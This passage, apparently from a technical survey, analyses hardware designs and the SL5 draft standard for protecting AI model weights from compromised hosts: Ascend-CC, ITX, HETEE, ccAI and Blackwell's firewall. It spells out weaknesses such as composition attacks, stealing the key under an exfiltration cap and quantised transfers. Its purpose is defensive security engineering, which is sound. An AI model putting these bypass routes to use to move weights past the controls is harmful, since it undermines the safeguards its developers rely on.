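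Vaswani and colleagues make a related criticism of GuardNN, an earlier accelerator design that also removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. GuardNN has instructions for decrypting inputs and encrypting outputs, but an attacker who controls the CPU can reorder instructions, so it cannot guarantee integrity.

Ascend-CC's sequence code addresses this problem because the extra copy would change the sequence. A dishonest user can approve any list of addresses but not a new order of programs, because that requires a new value of *s*, and only the model's owner and the NPU have the key to compute it.

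The sequence code covers the programs, but it may not cover the data addresses in each task, which specify what the program should read. The published checks apply to the programs' addresses, contents and order, and neither Ascend paper describes a check on the data addresses. The rule against overlapping memory prevents the most obvious abuse, which is for the host to declare the weights to be the result. But a host might still point a genuine task at the weights instead of its normal input, so that some of their values reach the output. This is an inference from the published design. Nobody has demonstrated it, and the firmware may contain a check that the papers leave out. ITX should avoid the problem because its compiler fixes the data flow inside the encrypted program.

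Composition attacks also explain why the NPU serves only one user at a time. A dishonest model owner could write a program that copies the user's input to the output. This is harmless with one user, since only that user can decrypt the output. Dhar and colleagues point out that if there were two users, the program could copy one user's data into the other's results. They suggest that a later version could label each memory page with its owner and track data as it moves, but this would mean moving memory management from the host to the NPU.

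A sequence check also does not establish that the approved sequence is safe. If the model's own code has a bug that copies weights to the output, the check will still pass. Dhar and colleagues treat such bugs as out of scope.

### What the Ascend design costs

Dhar and colleagues compared the protected NPU with the same NPU running its normal software. The inference tests used one request at a time.

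| Workload | Overhead |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), 50-token input | 16% |
| GPT-Neo, 2,000-token input | 0.9% |
| Llama 2, Llama 3 and CodeLlama (7 to 13 billion parameters) | generally under 0.1% |
| Training ResNet-152 | 0.0003% |
| Training nanoGPT (162 million parameters) | 0.16% |

The large models do well because the NPU decrypts the weights only once. For each request after that, it processes only a short input and a short result, which takes very little time compared with running the model. The training results come only from small models.

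Protection makes loading a model noticeably slower. For GPT-Neo, it added about 0.17 seconds, or 50% to 71% of the normal loading time. The four Arm cores can decrypt up to 6.1 GB per second, so 16 GB of weights would take at least 2.6 seconds. Changing the host's mappings for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about 7 seconds with 4 KB pages. With 1 GB pages, each page took about 15 microseconds, so the delay is negligible.

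The conference's reviewers were concerned that the team had tested only fairly small language models. Dhar and colleagues replied that the relative overhead falls as models grow, because more of the time goes into calculation. That is reasonable for a model on one chip, but the 13-billion-parameter model already ran out of memory when its input exceeded about 2,000 tokens, and a larger one would have to be divided between several NPUs. Those NPUs exchange data at up to 60 GB per second, about ten times faster than the Arm cores can encrypt it. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a model this way would need dedicated encryption hardware, which would remove Ascend-CC's main advantage over ITX.

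The team added about 2,000 lines of code to build GuardAIn and support it in the AI software. This count includes changes to host software, which the customer doesn't have to trust, and omits existing firmware that the customer does have to trust, so it doesn't measure the size of the trusted code. That firmware includes a minimal Linux kernel on the control processor, which is probably far larger than the additions. The 2024 paper gives no figure. The team also decided not to publish its source code, so a customer can confirm which firmware is running but can't inspect it.

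### How far "no trust in the host" goes

The claim is fairly strong for confidentiality and most of integrity. No confidential VM holds the keys, so the attacks on AMD's page-ownership table and Intel's attestation keys would not reveal the model's weights. The claim does not extend to availability, since the host can end a protected job in ITX at any time and Ascend-CC excludes denial of service.

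The host can also time an IPU's transfers and see the number and size of the batches, but not their contents. On the Ascend NPU, the host can see the model's structure too, because its software builds the task queue from a list of layers. The model's owner can replace the layers' names with random strings, but a competitor might still recognise the design from the number of layers and the sizes of their programs.

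Neither ITX nor Ascend-CC is well suited to interactive services. ITX suits a training job that the compiler can plan from start to finish. For inference with a few known clients, each client could have its own key. For a public chatbot, Vaswani and colleagues suggest a trusted front-end server that receives users' requests and re-encrypts them in batches for the IPU. That server would run in a CPU TEE, perhaps on another machine, so an attack like TEE.fail could expose the prompts, though not the weights.

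Ascend-CC is easier for programmers because they can keep their existing code in PyTorch, an AI framework. But the underlying software now requires an approved sequence of tasks, and the user's computer has to be online to approve the addresses. It is unclear how this would work for a researcher who tries one operation at a time, since nobody would have approved the sequence in advance.

The customer also has to trust the accelerator's manufacturer, which designs the chip and signs the firmware. In ITX, a faulty compiler could change the computation. Participants who distrust each other can reduce this risk by compiling the job separately and checking that the resulting programs match.

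The cloud provider may keep some influence through the certificates that identify genuine chips. Dhar and colleagues assume that the provider has a public-key infrastructure for this purpose. If the provider could issue the certificates, it could certify an emulated NPU and read everything customers send to it, so customers should insist on certificates from the manufacturer. Vaswani and colleagues are inconsistent about who approves firmware updates for ITX, naming the manufacturer in one place and the cloud provider in another. The CCU accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a dishonest provider couldn't install its own, but it might be able to keep approving a signed version with a known flaw.

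### From prototype to product

The published evidence for both designs comes from prototypes. The GC200 contains the ITX circuits, but Vaswani and colleagues tested them on a board that was not for sale and wrote that "significant work remains" before production. Dhar and colleagues tested modified firmware on a 910A and do not describe a commercial release. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that accelerator TEEs in general were not yet widely deployed, mainly because of large amounts of trusted code and poor compatibility.

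A GC200 or Ascend server may therefore have these protections switched off or lack them entirely. To provide them, the vendor would need to supply production firmware, certificates for each chip and a way for customers to check the attestation report. The SL5 draft standard calls for accelerators that can reject requests from their host, which may give vendors a reason to do this. For accelerators without these protections, some researchers have put a trusted controller on the PCIe path.

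## HETEE and ccAI: putting a trusted controller on the PCIe path

A controller between the host and an ordinary accelerator can block the host's requests before they reach the accelerator. This could protect accelerators that have no security features, including the older GPUs that many clouds still use. HETEE and ccAI are research designs that use such a controller. HETEE takes enumeration of protected accelerators away from the host, while ccAI leaves enumeration with the host and inspects every packet.

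### HETEE: a second computer that owns the accelerators

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes a security controller with its own processor, memory and operating system. The controller sits in a tamper-resistant box with the accelerators and a programmable PCIe switch, which connects the box to an ordinary server. Several computers can share this type of switch, but only the security controller uses its management port. The controller sets the routing tables through that port, which lets it control which devices are visible to the host.

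Each computer on the switch enumerates its own devices in the usual way. Suppose a server has four GPUs and a customer wants protected use of one. The GPU changes hands roughly like this:

1. The controller tells the host to stop the GPU's current work.
2. The controller changes the switch's routing tables. The GPU disappears from the host's PCIe bus and appears on the controller's.
3. The controller's operating system enumerates the GPU and gives it BAR addresses in the controller's own address space. The host's old addresses no longer lead to it.
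4. The controller wipes the GPU and loads its driver.
5. The customer sends encrypted programs and data by way of the host. The controller decrypts them, runs the job and encrypts the results.
6. After the job, the controller wipes the GPU again and can return it to the host.

During the job, the host can reach the GPU only by using the controller as a proxy. The host puts encrypted tasks into a queue in the controller's memory, which the switch maps into the host's address space, and collects encrypted results. The host doesn't run the GPU's driver, so the traffic between driver and GPU stays inside the box. This hides activity patterns better than the H100 does. Zhu and colleagues say the host learns only a task's total computing time and the intervals between uploads, though it can presumably also see the size of each encrypted task.

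Wang and colleagues list HETEE among the designs that don't need a CPU TEE, so a CPU key stolen through TEE.fail wouldn't help an attacker impersonate its controller.

The wipe in step 4 is hard to do both quickly and completely. On an NVIDIA TITAN X, Zhu and colleagues found that the vendor's reset command took 975 milliseconds and cleared the main memory areas, but they couldn't tell what else it cleared. Their own programs overwrote the registers, caches and 12 GB of memory in about 94 milliseconds. Only switching off the power cleared everything, and that took minutes.

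A change to firmware stored on the accelerator board would survive even a power cycle. HETEE's attestation report covers the controller's firmware and system software but not the accelerator's, on the grounds that the controller has wiped the accelerator. A host that had installed an old, signed firmware version with a known flaw might therefore keep some influence over the GPU after losing access to it.

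The prototype tested HETEE's speed but not its isolation. Zhu and colleagues couldn't find a GPU driver for the controller's Arm processor, so the controller decrypted each task and sent it back to the host, which ran the GPU software. They also used a simpler PCIe switch. With one GPU, throughput fell by an average of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training on image-recognition networks, and the time for a single inference more than doubled.

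### ccAI: a filter that reads every packet

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as the survey, instead runs the customer's software, including the accelerator's normal driver, in a confidential VM. A hardware controller sits between the server's PCIe slot and the accelerator and appears to the host as a standard PCIe switch. The host enumerates the accelerator through the controller, and the IOMMU settings don't change.

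The controller reads each packet's header, which gives the packet's type, sender, destination and address. It looks these up in two tables, using the first to discard packets from unauthorised senders and the second to determine how to handle the rest.

| Packet | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Any request from an unauthorised sender | Discards it |
| Customer data, model parameters, results | Encrypts or decrypts the contents and checks their integrity |
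| Commands and generic program code | Checks integrity and, for some registers, whether the value is acceptable |
| Interrupts and reads of harmless information | Passes it on unchanged |

In an example from the paper, a data write from the VM to an address between 0x1000 and 0x5000 goes to the decryption engine, while a command written to an address between 0x8000 and 0x9000 goes through in plaintext after an integrity check. The VM can update these rules during operation, and it encrypts them so that the host can't substitute its own.

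The accelerator and its driver can stay unchanged because the controller and a small kernel module in the VM, the Adaptor, do the encryption for them. Suppose the GPU needs a batch of input data from the VM:

1. The driver orders the transfer, as it would on an unprotected machine.
2. The GPU sends DMA read requests. The controller intercepts them and reports their addresses and sizes to the Adaptor.
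3. The Adaptor finds the data in the VM's memory, encrypts it and puts it in a bounce buffer.
4. The controller fetches the ciphertext, checks it, decrypts it and delivers plaintext to the GPU.

Wang and colleagues had to reduce the number of messages this requires. The controller reports requests in batches, and the Adaptor announces a whole region of encrypted data with one write. They also used the CPU's encryption instructions and several cores. Without these changes, the system took roughly eight to ten times as long to respond.

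Someone still has to write suitable rules for each accelerator. If a rule marks a sensitive address as harmless, data sent to or from that address crosses the host's bus in plaintext. Good rules may be hard to write for NVIDIA's registers, which are largely undocumented.

The tables also have to distinguish the customer's VM from the hypervisor. The sender field may not be enough, because a processor's reads and writes normally carry the root complex's ID whichever VM issued them. A forged write should still fail because the hypervisor lacks the key. Reads are a greater concern because an example rule lets read requests through unchecked, so confidentiality then depends on the controller encrypting the reply. Wang and colleagues say the tables block unauthorised requests from the host, but they don't explain how the controller distinguishes those requests from the VM's.

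### Five accelerators and their overheads

Wang and colleagues built the controller on an Intel FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and tested it with five accelerators from three companies. Each accelerator processed one request at a time, with a 512-token input.

| Accelerator | Language model | Added response time |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.58% |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.86% |
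| Enflame S60 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.34% |
| NVIDIA T4 | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 2.40% |
| Tenstorrent N150d | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 1.23% |

The paper's headline overhead range is 0.05% to 5.67%, where the upper figure is for total response time on the A100 with 48 simultaneous requests. This range doesn't cover every measurement, since the delay before the first token rose by as much as 6.13% in another test. With larger models on the A100, up to 83 billion parameters in heavily compressed form, the overhead stayed below 5%.

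These figures are low partly because inference moves little data once the weights are on the accelerator. Halving the speed of the PCIe link raised the overhead from 0.68% to 4.55%. The paper does not give the controller's maximum throughput or make clear whether the unprotected runs also used a confidential VM. If they did, these percentages exclude the overhead of protecting the VM itself.

Wang and colleagues compare their result with earlier studies that found more than 20% added latency on the H100. But Asad and Grunseid's tuned B200 lost under 1%, so ccAI is not clearly faster than protection built into a GPU. Its main advantage is that it works with accelerators that lack built-in protection.

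### Trust, wiring and cost

| | HETEE | ccAI |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerates the protected accelerator | Controller | Host |
| Trusted components | Controller, its Linux system and GPU software; accelerator firmware | Controller; confidential VM and CPU TEE; accelerator firmware |
| Plaintext on PCIe wiring | Between controller and accelerators | Between controller and accelerator |
| Handling of customer data | One controller for several accelerators | One controller for each accelerator |
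| Hardware cost | Estimated at $2,779 for eight GPUs | No published price |
| Effect of a controller failure | All protected jobs on that server stop | One accelerator stops |

Zhu and colleagues call HETEE's controller the only unit that needs to be trusted, but it runs a lot of software, including Linux, the GPU driver, CUDA and AI frameworks such as TensorFlow. It also runs customers' programs, separated only by Linux containers. A customer whose program escaped its container might reach other customers' data, and perhaps the switch's routing tables. ccAI's controller doesn't run customers' programs, but ccAI depends on the CPU's TEE, so it inherits the host CPU's weaknesses, such as those exploited by attacks on AMD's page-ownership table.

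Both designs send plaintext over a short stretch of PCIe wiring, because an ordinary accelerator can't decrypt data. A probe on those wires could record model weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest enclosing the hardware in a mesh that detects drilling, or adding circuits that destroy themselves. In ccAI, pressure and temperature sensors monitor a sealed chassis, and the controller records their readings for its attestation report. A customer who checked the report only at the start would not learn if someone opened the chassis later. Neither paper reports testing an enclosure.

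HETEE's shared controller can also become a bottleneck. With the GoogLeNet network and small batches, four protected GPUs together achieved only 80% of the throughput of one unprotected GPU, while four unprotected GPUs achieved 161%. With the much larger ResNet-152 and bigger batches, the protected GPUs came within about 6% of the unprotected ones. ccAI avoids sharing by giving each accelerator its own controller, but a server with eight accelerators then needs eight controllers.

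The HETEE cost estimate covers a $999 controller, two switch chips at $590 each and two circuit boards at $300 each, but not the tamper-resistant box. The total was about 4% of the price of eight V100s, then NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPU, but 17% of the price of eight P4s, a cheaper model.

Large models often need several accelerators, but the ccAI prototype protects only one, for one VM. Wang and colleagues leave support for multiple accelerators and other connectors, such as the SXM sockets on many Hopper GPUs, to future work. Data that GPUs exchange over NVLink would bypass a controller on the PCIe path, so those links would need their own protection.

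In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues announce the release of a ccAI product, but they give no price or technical details. The product's controller may differ from the research prototype's.

### When accelerators belong to a pool

Protection built around one host relies on the accelerator being attached to that host. A large cloud may instead group similar accelerators in racks and assign them to jobs as needed. One job might use a confidential VM in one rack, four NPUs in another and storage in a third.

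Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues argue in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* that host-centred designs don't suit this arrangement. PCIe and CXL, a newer connection, both have a single root, so one host controls each tree of devices. Trusted device assignment can secure the path from a VM to an accelerator on the same server, but not to one in another rack. ccAI's controller has the same limitation.

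HETEE goes further, but not far enough for a large data centre. *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version for a whole rack. According to Dhar and colleagues, this version places small trusted computers, called "proxy nodes", between the controller and the GPUs. Each proxy node serves one customer at a time, and a job must move to another node to use that node's accelerator. Dhar and colleagues put the limit at one rack and about 60 nodes.

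Their own design has a controller in each rack, which keeps a table of each job's devices and encryption key. Suppose job 1 has devices A and B, and job 2 has device C. The controller lets A and B exchange plaintext within its sealed container but blocks traffic between A and C. If A sends data to a device in another rack, the controller in A's rack encrypts it with job 1's key and the controller in the other rack decrypts it. Accelerators with their own TEEs can communicate with the VM directly, without going through the controllers.

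The cloud provider still decides which devices a job gets. The controller collects attestation reports for all of them, and the customer compares the reports with the list of devices it requested. Once the customer has accepted them, any change the provider makes to the assignment triggers a new check, so a job that needs an extra GPU would have to repeat the attestation.

Dhar and colleagues report an average overhead of 1.5% to 5%. They produced a chip layout for the part of the controller that handles data, simulated the storage drives and ran AI models on a small Huawei development board, rather than testing a working data centre. Their claim that one controller chip could serve 2,236 NPUs comes from dividing the chip's data rate by the low rate each NPU needs for one slow image-recognition model. For a faster model the figure is 90, and they acknowledge that the number of PCIe lanes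 would also limit how many NPUs a chip could serve. One chip handles about 13 GB per second, so it would take five to keep up with a single sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link.

### What moving control achieves

A dedicated controller can be much easier to inspect than a hypervisor. The data-handling part of Dhar and colleagues' controller is about 2,500 lines of hardware code. ccAI adds 3,100 lines of software to each VM, plus the circuits on its FPGA. These counts exclude the existing firmware, drivers and operating system that a ccAI customer must also trust.

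The customer then needs proof that the controller is genuine. In ccAI, a security module on the controller signs an attestation report, and the manufacturer installs the key that identifies the module. If the cloud provider also makes the controller, a customer who distrusts the provider gains little from that signature.

The controller must also verify what is attached to it. Some accelerators can identify themselves with a built-in key. For those that can't, Wang and colleagues suggest software-based attestation or a direct connection that the accelerator's maker would have to provide. Without any of these, the customer has to trust whoever put the accelerator in the chassis and sealed it.

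If all this holds, the host cannot read the job's data or change it unnoticed. The host can still withhold jobs and results, so availability depends on it, and all three designs exclude denial of service from their threat models.

Both designs leave some activity patterns visible to the host, but ccAI exposes more. HETEE's host sees encrypted tasks going in and results coming out. ccAI's host also sees the address, size and time of each packet, and it can read the commands that ccAI leaves in plaintext. It might infer the model's architecture from the sequence of commands. The H100 makes this harder by encrypting the contents of its command messages.

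The accelerator behind the controller is still an ordinary one that carries out any request it receives. It has no defence of its own against an attacker who finds a flaw in the filter or reaches the wires behind it.

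## The SL5 draft standard: requiring the accelerator to refuse its host

A controller on the PCIe path protects an accelerator that cannot block the host itself. The SL5 draft standard, a set of security requirements for AI data centres, instead calls for accelerators that can.

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, a US research organisation. The report maps 38 ways to attack model weights and estimates how feasible each one is, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. An SL5 system should have a plausible chance of stopping a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber organisations, which have state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. It is sensible to assume such an attacker will get control of some hosts.

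The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, published version 0.1 of the SL5 standard in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, expect significant refinement, though no later version seems to have appeared. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It adds guidance to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so its requirements have codes such as SC-49.

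Most of the accelerator requirements apply inside Weight Enclaves. These are isolated networks, each in a single facility, that contain every machine with direct access to the protected models. They sit within a larger network that has no outside connections.

### What the accelerator must do

Under the draft, a job on an SL5 accelerator would go roughly like this:

1. The accelerator starts and checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, using a key that the manufacturer embedded in the hardware (SI-7(10)).
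2. It proves its identity and firmware version to whoever owns the data (IA-3). The keys for this are in a secure element, a protected part of the accelerator that the host cannot read (SC-28(3)).
3. The host copies encrypted weights into the accelerator's memory.
4. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory and then decrypts the weights (SC-8(1)).
5. It checks the signature on each program before running it (SI-7(15)).
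6. It encrypts the results and then gives the host access to them (SC-8(1)).

The order of steps 4 and 6 matters. If the accelerator decrypted the weights one millisecond before it closed the memory, a host reading at 64 GB per second could copy 64 MB in that time.

SC-49 requires the accelerator to be a separate security domain that blocks the host from reaching sensitive memory through DMA or any other route. The accelerator must hold the access settings, and the host must not be able to override them, even with full privileges. An ordinary IOMMU is instead under the host's control, because host software writes its tables. Under SC-49, the host still handles enumeration and can choose the accelerator's bus number and BAR addresses.

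SI-7(15) is probably the hardest requirement to meet. It covers the customer's own programs as well as firmware, and it requires protection against composition attacks. One remedy in the draft is firmware that checks the order of tasks, as in Ascend-CC. The other is to allow only fused kernels (programs that each combine many operations) that have been verified not to leak data, alone or together.

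The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* suggests that fused kernels avoid involving the chip's vendor. This seems optimistic, because a compromised host could submit a different program. The accelerator therefore needs a way to refuse that program, and the vendor would normally have to build it.

### Turning the controls into acceptance tests

SR-5(2) tells organisations to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They should verify that memory isolation keeps the host out, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A buyer could turn the controls into tests like these, with the tester in full control of the host:

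| Control | Test | Could a host-enumerated PCIe device pass? |
|---|---|---|
| SC-49 | Put a known pattern in protected memory. Read and write every BAR address, move the BARs, and repeat from another PCIe device. | Yes, if its own hardware checks each access |
| SC-8(1), order | Read a buffer continuously while the accelerator decrypts an input and returns a result. | Yes, if the host never sees plaintext |
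| SC-8(1), links | Record the traffic between two accelerators. | Yes, if the chips encrypt it |
| SC-28(3) and IA-3 | Try to read the keys from the host. Have a remote verifier check a fresh report without relying on a CPU TEE. | Yes, if the accelerator has its own root of trust |
| SI-7(10) | Offer firmware with one bit changed. | Yes |
| SI-7(15) | Submit an unsigned program, then signed programs in an unapproved order. | Yes in principle, but this needs special firmware or hardware |

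Host enumeration does not prevent a device from passing any of these tests. It would matter if a test required the accelerator to keep working after the host resets it, or to hide when it transfers data. The draft's list of features for accelerator contracts includes neither requirement. The listed features cover confidentiality and integrity, but the host can still interrupt the accelerator's work and observe most of its activity patterns.

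The buyer should also try loading old firmware that has a valid signature and a known flaw. SI-7(10) as written would let the accelerator accept it, although the attestation report should show the firmware version.

No design with published evidence clearly passes every test. Gu and colleagues' scan of the H100's registers was a partial SC-49 test because it covered reads but not writes. The H100 should pass the order test because its protected memory is closed to the host before any data arrives. Ascend-CC should pass it too because it removes the host's access for each job. But Ascend-CC would need new hardware to encrypt traffic between chips at full speed, and the ITX prototype sends that traffic in plaintext.

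Testing a sample works better for design faults than for tampering. A design fault affects every chip, so a good test of one chip is enough to reveal it. If an attacker has altered 1% of a large delivery, the buyer would have to test 299 chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. If the attacker has altered one chip in 10,000, testing 299 gives only about a 3% chance. An altered chip might also pass the test, for example because the change stays inactive until it receives a secret command.

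### Does Blackwell's isolation depend on the CPU?

The SL5 Task Force cites NVIDIA's Blackwell as an example of a chip that falls short, saying it relies on a CPU TEE to isolate memory and verify code instead of controlling both itself. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's description of a firewall on the GPU.

The whole system needs a CPU TEE. Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA's confidential mode "cannot operate independently". For the single-GPU version of that mode on Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list host kernels for Intel TDX and AMD SEV or SEV-SNP.

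But the CPU does not operate the firewall. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, firmware on the GPU sets up the protections automatically when the GPU starts in confidential mode, and hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. The functions divide like this:

| Function | Where it happens | Needs the CPU's TEE? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures on GPU firmware | GPU | No |
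| Blocking the host from registers and protected memory | GPU | No |
| Signing the GPU's attestation report | GPU | No |
| Checking the report and marking the GPU as ready | Confidential VM | Yes |
| Keeping the VM's copy of the session keys secret | Confidential VM | Yes |
| Encrypting weights for the bounce buffer and decrypting results | Confidential VM | Yes |
| Choosing which programs run and which data to copy out | Confidential VM | Yes |

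The Task Force's statement is therefore wrong about the barrier but right about its effect. If an attacker breaks into the confidential VM by corrupting AMD's page-ownership table, the GPU's firewall stays closed and the attacker still can't read the weights through a BAR. But the attacker can now send the GPU a valid command to copy the weights out, and the copy engine encrypts them with a session key that the attacker also has.

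Whether Blackwell meets SC-49 depends on how strictly a buyer reads it. Blackwell might well pass a test that only tries BARs and DMA. But SC-49 also covers any "other mechanism", and a copy command from software on the host CPU arguably counts as one.

The GPU checks the signatures on its own firmware without help from the CPU, but NVIDIA describes no similar check on customers' programs. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the goal is for existing code to run unchanged. The GPU therefore probably accepts any program the VM's driver sends, which would not satisfy SI-7(15).

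The Task Force adds that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, but NVIDIA excludes only sophisticated ones. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper lists protection against interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory, which the host CPU uses, among NVIDIA's goals for confidential computing. The GPU's encryption can protect the PCIe link, but the CPU has to protect DDR memory. TEE.fail recovered keys with a DDR5 interposer two months after the current version of the white paper, so at least the goal of protecting DDR memory depends on the CPU in practice.

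### Anthropic's designs for confidential inference

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, helps clarify the CPU's role. It sets out two approaches, each with two variants.

In the native approach, the accelerator has its own TEE. The stricter variant uses only that TEE. The accelerator either generates the decryption key or gets it from a key server that has checked its attestation report. Programs on the host only relay ciphertext, so they need no protection. In the other variant, a CPU TEE decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the H100 as an example of native support, and its bounce buffers follow this two-TEE variant.

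The bridged approach attaches an accelerator that lacks such features to a CPU enclave. The hypervisor or hardware in the CPU can reserve the accelerator for that enclave, or the designer can treat the whole virtual machine as the enclave. Data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not airtight. They say the accelerator also needs memory encryption and internal isolation, with its debugging features switched off.

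Suppose an attacker fully controls the host CPU, including its TEE. With a single TEE on the accelerator, the attacker can stop the job but sees only ciphertext. With two TEEs, the attacker obtains the session keys and any data passing through the CPU. In the bridged design, the attacker can use the accelerator directly. Only the single-TEE variant fits the SL5 controls well.

The single-TEE variant also has the least support in commercial hardware. The accelerator has to check requests, obtain keys and manage memory without help from a trusted driver. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover the links between accelerators, which SC-8(1) requires the accelerators to encrypt.

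For the two highest security levels, RAND requires that the key for the weights be generated and stored inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic find this awkward for some current enclaves, which have no permanent storage. Such an enclave would have to keep the key in its encrypted memory and never shut down, so a host could destroy the key by resetting the machine. A secure element of the kind in SC-28(3) could avoid the problem by preserving keys through a reset.

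### A limit on what can leave

All these measures could fail against a state attacker, so the draft also limits how much an attacker can take. SC-7(10) requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The organisation sets the cap according to the size of its model, and the Task Force lists the right value as an open question.

Take a cap of 1 Mbit per second as an illustration. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10^12 bits, so sending it takes

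8 × 10^12 / 10^6 = 8 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 93 days. The same weights could cross a sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link from the accelerator to the host in about 16 seconds.

| Secret | PCIe link at 64 GB per second | Enclave boundary at 1 Mbit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | Effectively at once | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 10 MB of fine-tuned parameters | 0.16 milliseconds | 80 seconds |
| 16 GB model | 0.25 seconds | 36 hours |
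| 1 TB model | 16 seconds | 93 days |

The cap works even if host isolation fails completely. A hostile host could copy the whole model from the accelerator to a disk in 16 seconds, but the disk would still be inside the enclave. Sending the model out over the network would take months even at the full rate the cap allows, and the organisation could notice in that time. This protection depends on the host being unable to change the cap, which is why the draft specifies a hardware cap. It also depends on guards and inspections to stop somebody from carrying the disk out.

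Keys and other short secrets get no useful protection, because any link fast enough for ordinary work can send them almost immediately. This can also weaken the protection of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a model owner can keep encrypted weights in less secure storage, such as a cloud service. An attacker who has already copied them needs only the key to steal the model, and the key crosses the boundary in a fraction of a millisecond.

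The transfer could also take about 23 days instead of 93 if the weights use 16 bits per parameter and the attacker needs only a 4-bit version. It would also take about 23 days if the attacker controls four enclaves that hold the same model, each with its own 1 Mbit cap, and takes a quarter of the weights from each. An organisation should therefore base the cap on the smallest useful copy of the model and count all its enclaves together.

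The cap also limits legitimate output. At four bytes per token, 1 Mbit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, or 2.7 billion a day. That may be plenty for internal research but too little for a popular public service. Raising the cap to 100 Mbit per second would cut the time needed to transfer a terabyte to about 22 hours. To reduce traffic across the boundary, the draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. It also acknowledges that the method assumes a model much larger than the outputs that must leave.

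The cap protects only confidentiality. A hostile host could still alter results, or fill the narrow link with junk and block legitimate answers. The cap also does not cover radio emissions or power consumption, which an attacker could use to carry signals out, much as telemetry could leak secrets at a rate set by its readings. The draft therefore requires shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, over a wide range of frequencies.

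### NIST's less specific draft

NIST has also begun work on AI data centres. In July 2026 it published an initial draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until 25 September. The draft analyses threats and gives basic recommendations, which NIST intends as groundwork for later guidelines, but a buyer couldn't use it to accept or reject a chip.

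Guo and Tomlinson's recommendations overlap with SL5 in places. They say some high-security data centres can limit the rate of data entering and leaving, whereas SC-7(10) requires a rate limit on outbound data. They recommend zero trust, hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, but don't specify whether the accelerator or the host should control memory isolation.

They do give more attention to firmware on the host. A management controller can change BIOS settings, install firmware and control how a server boots. An attacker who takes it over may be able to put malicious code in the server's UEFI firmware, where it survives reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. Fabricked showed how much damage hostile UEFI can do to a confidential VM, which supports the case for an accelerator that doesn't need a confidential VM.

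Guo and Tomlinson also describe attacks that restricting host access would not necessarily stop. A GPU that fails to clear its memory may leak one tenant's data to the next. Rowhammer, which changes stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells, can work on GPUs and make a model much less accurate. An attacker might do this with a program that the accelerator has accepted, so integrity is at risk even if the host can't access the memory directly.

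Their advice on monitoring is in tension with telemetry throttling. They recommend logging extensively and detecting anomalies in real time, and note that management controllers collect detailed temperature and power readings. An organisation that follows both drafts would have to decide who may see those readings.

### Getting suitable chips in time

SL5 accelerators may not be available by 2028 or 2029, a concern the Task Force lists first among its open questions on machine security. The Task Force also doubts whether checks on task order, or fused kernels, will be practical for training, inference and research into how models work.

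The security features have to be in the design before tape-out, when the vendor sends the finished design to the factory. Under SA-4, organisations should write the features into purchase contracts and approach vendors while the vendors are still planning the chip. A company that waits until it needs SL5 can't add the features in the six months that Thiergart and colleagues allow for activation.

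This gives the vendors a lot of power. A small AI company has little influence over NVIDIA's plans, and even a large one may not persuade a vendor to devote chip area and engineering time to a feature that few customers request. Vendors also have different priorities. VentureBeat's coverage of rack-scale systems contrasts NVIDIA, which builds confidential computing into every component, with AMD, which emphasises open standards for connecting accelerators.

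Buying from several vendors makes a company less dependent on any one of them, but each new chip needs its own security review. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal blog post by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing and that Anthropic uses them alongside Amazon's and NVIDIA's chips. If a company keeps the same weights on all three, an attacker can target whichever is least secure.

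The controls would also make everyday work slower and more expensive. The draft bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, so researchers would have to test and sign every program before running it there. Enclaves at different sites can't have a direct network connection, and transfers above the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media. The Task Force admits that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under these rules.

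The outbound cap sits at the network boundary and works with existing chips, so organisations can adopt it without waiting for new accelerators. Until accelerators can refuse their hosts, though, an SL5 enclave would have to rely on this cap, its physical security and the CPU's TEE to protect the weights from a compromised host.
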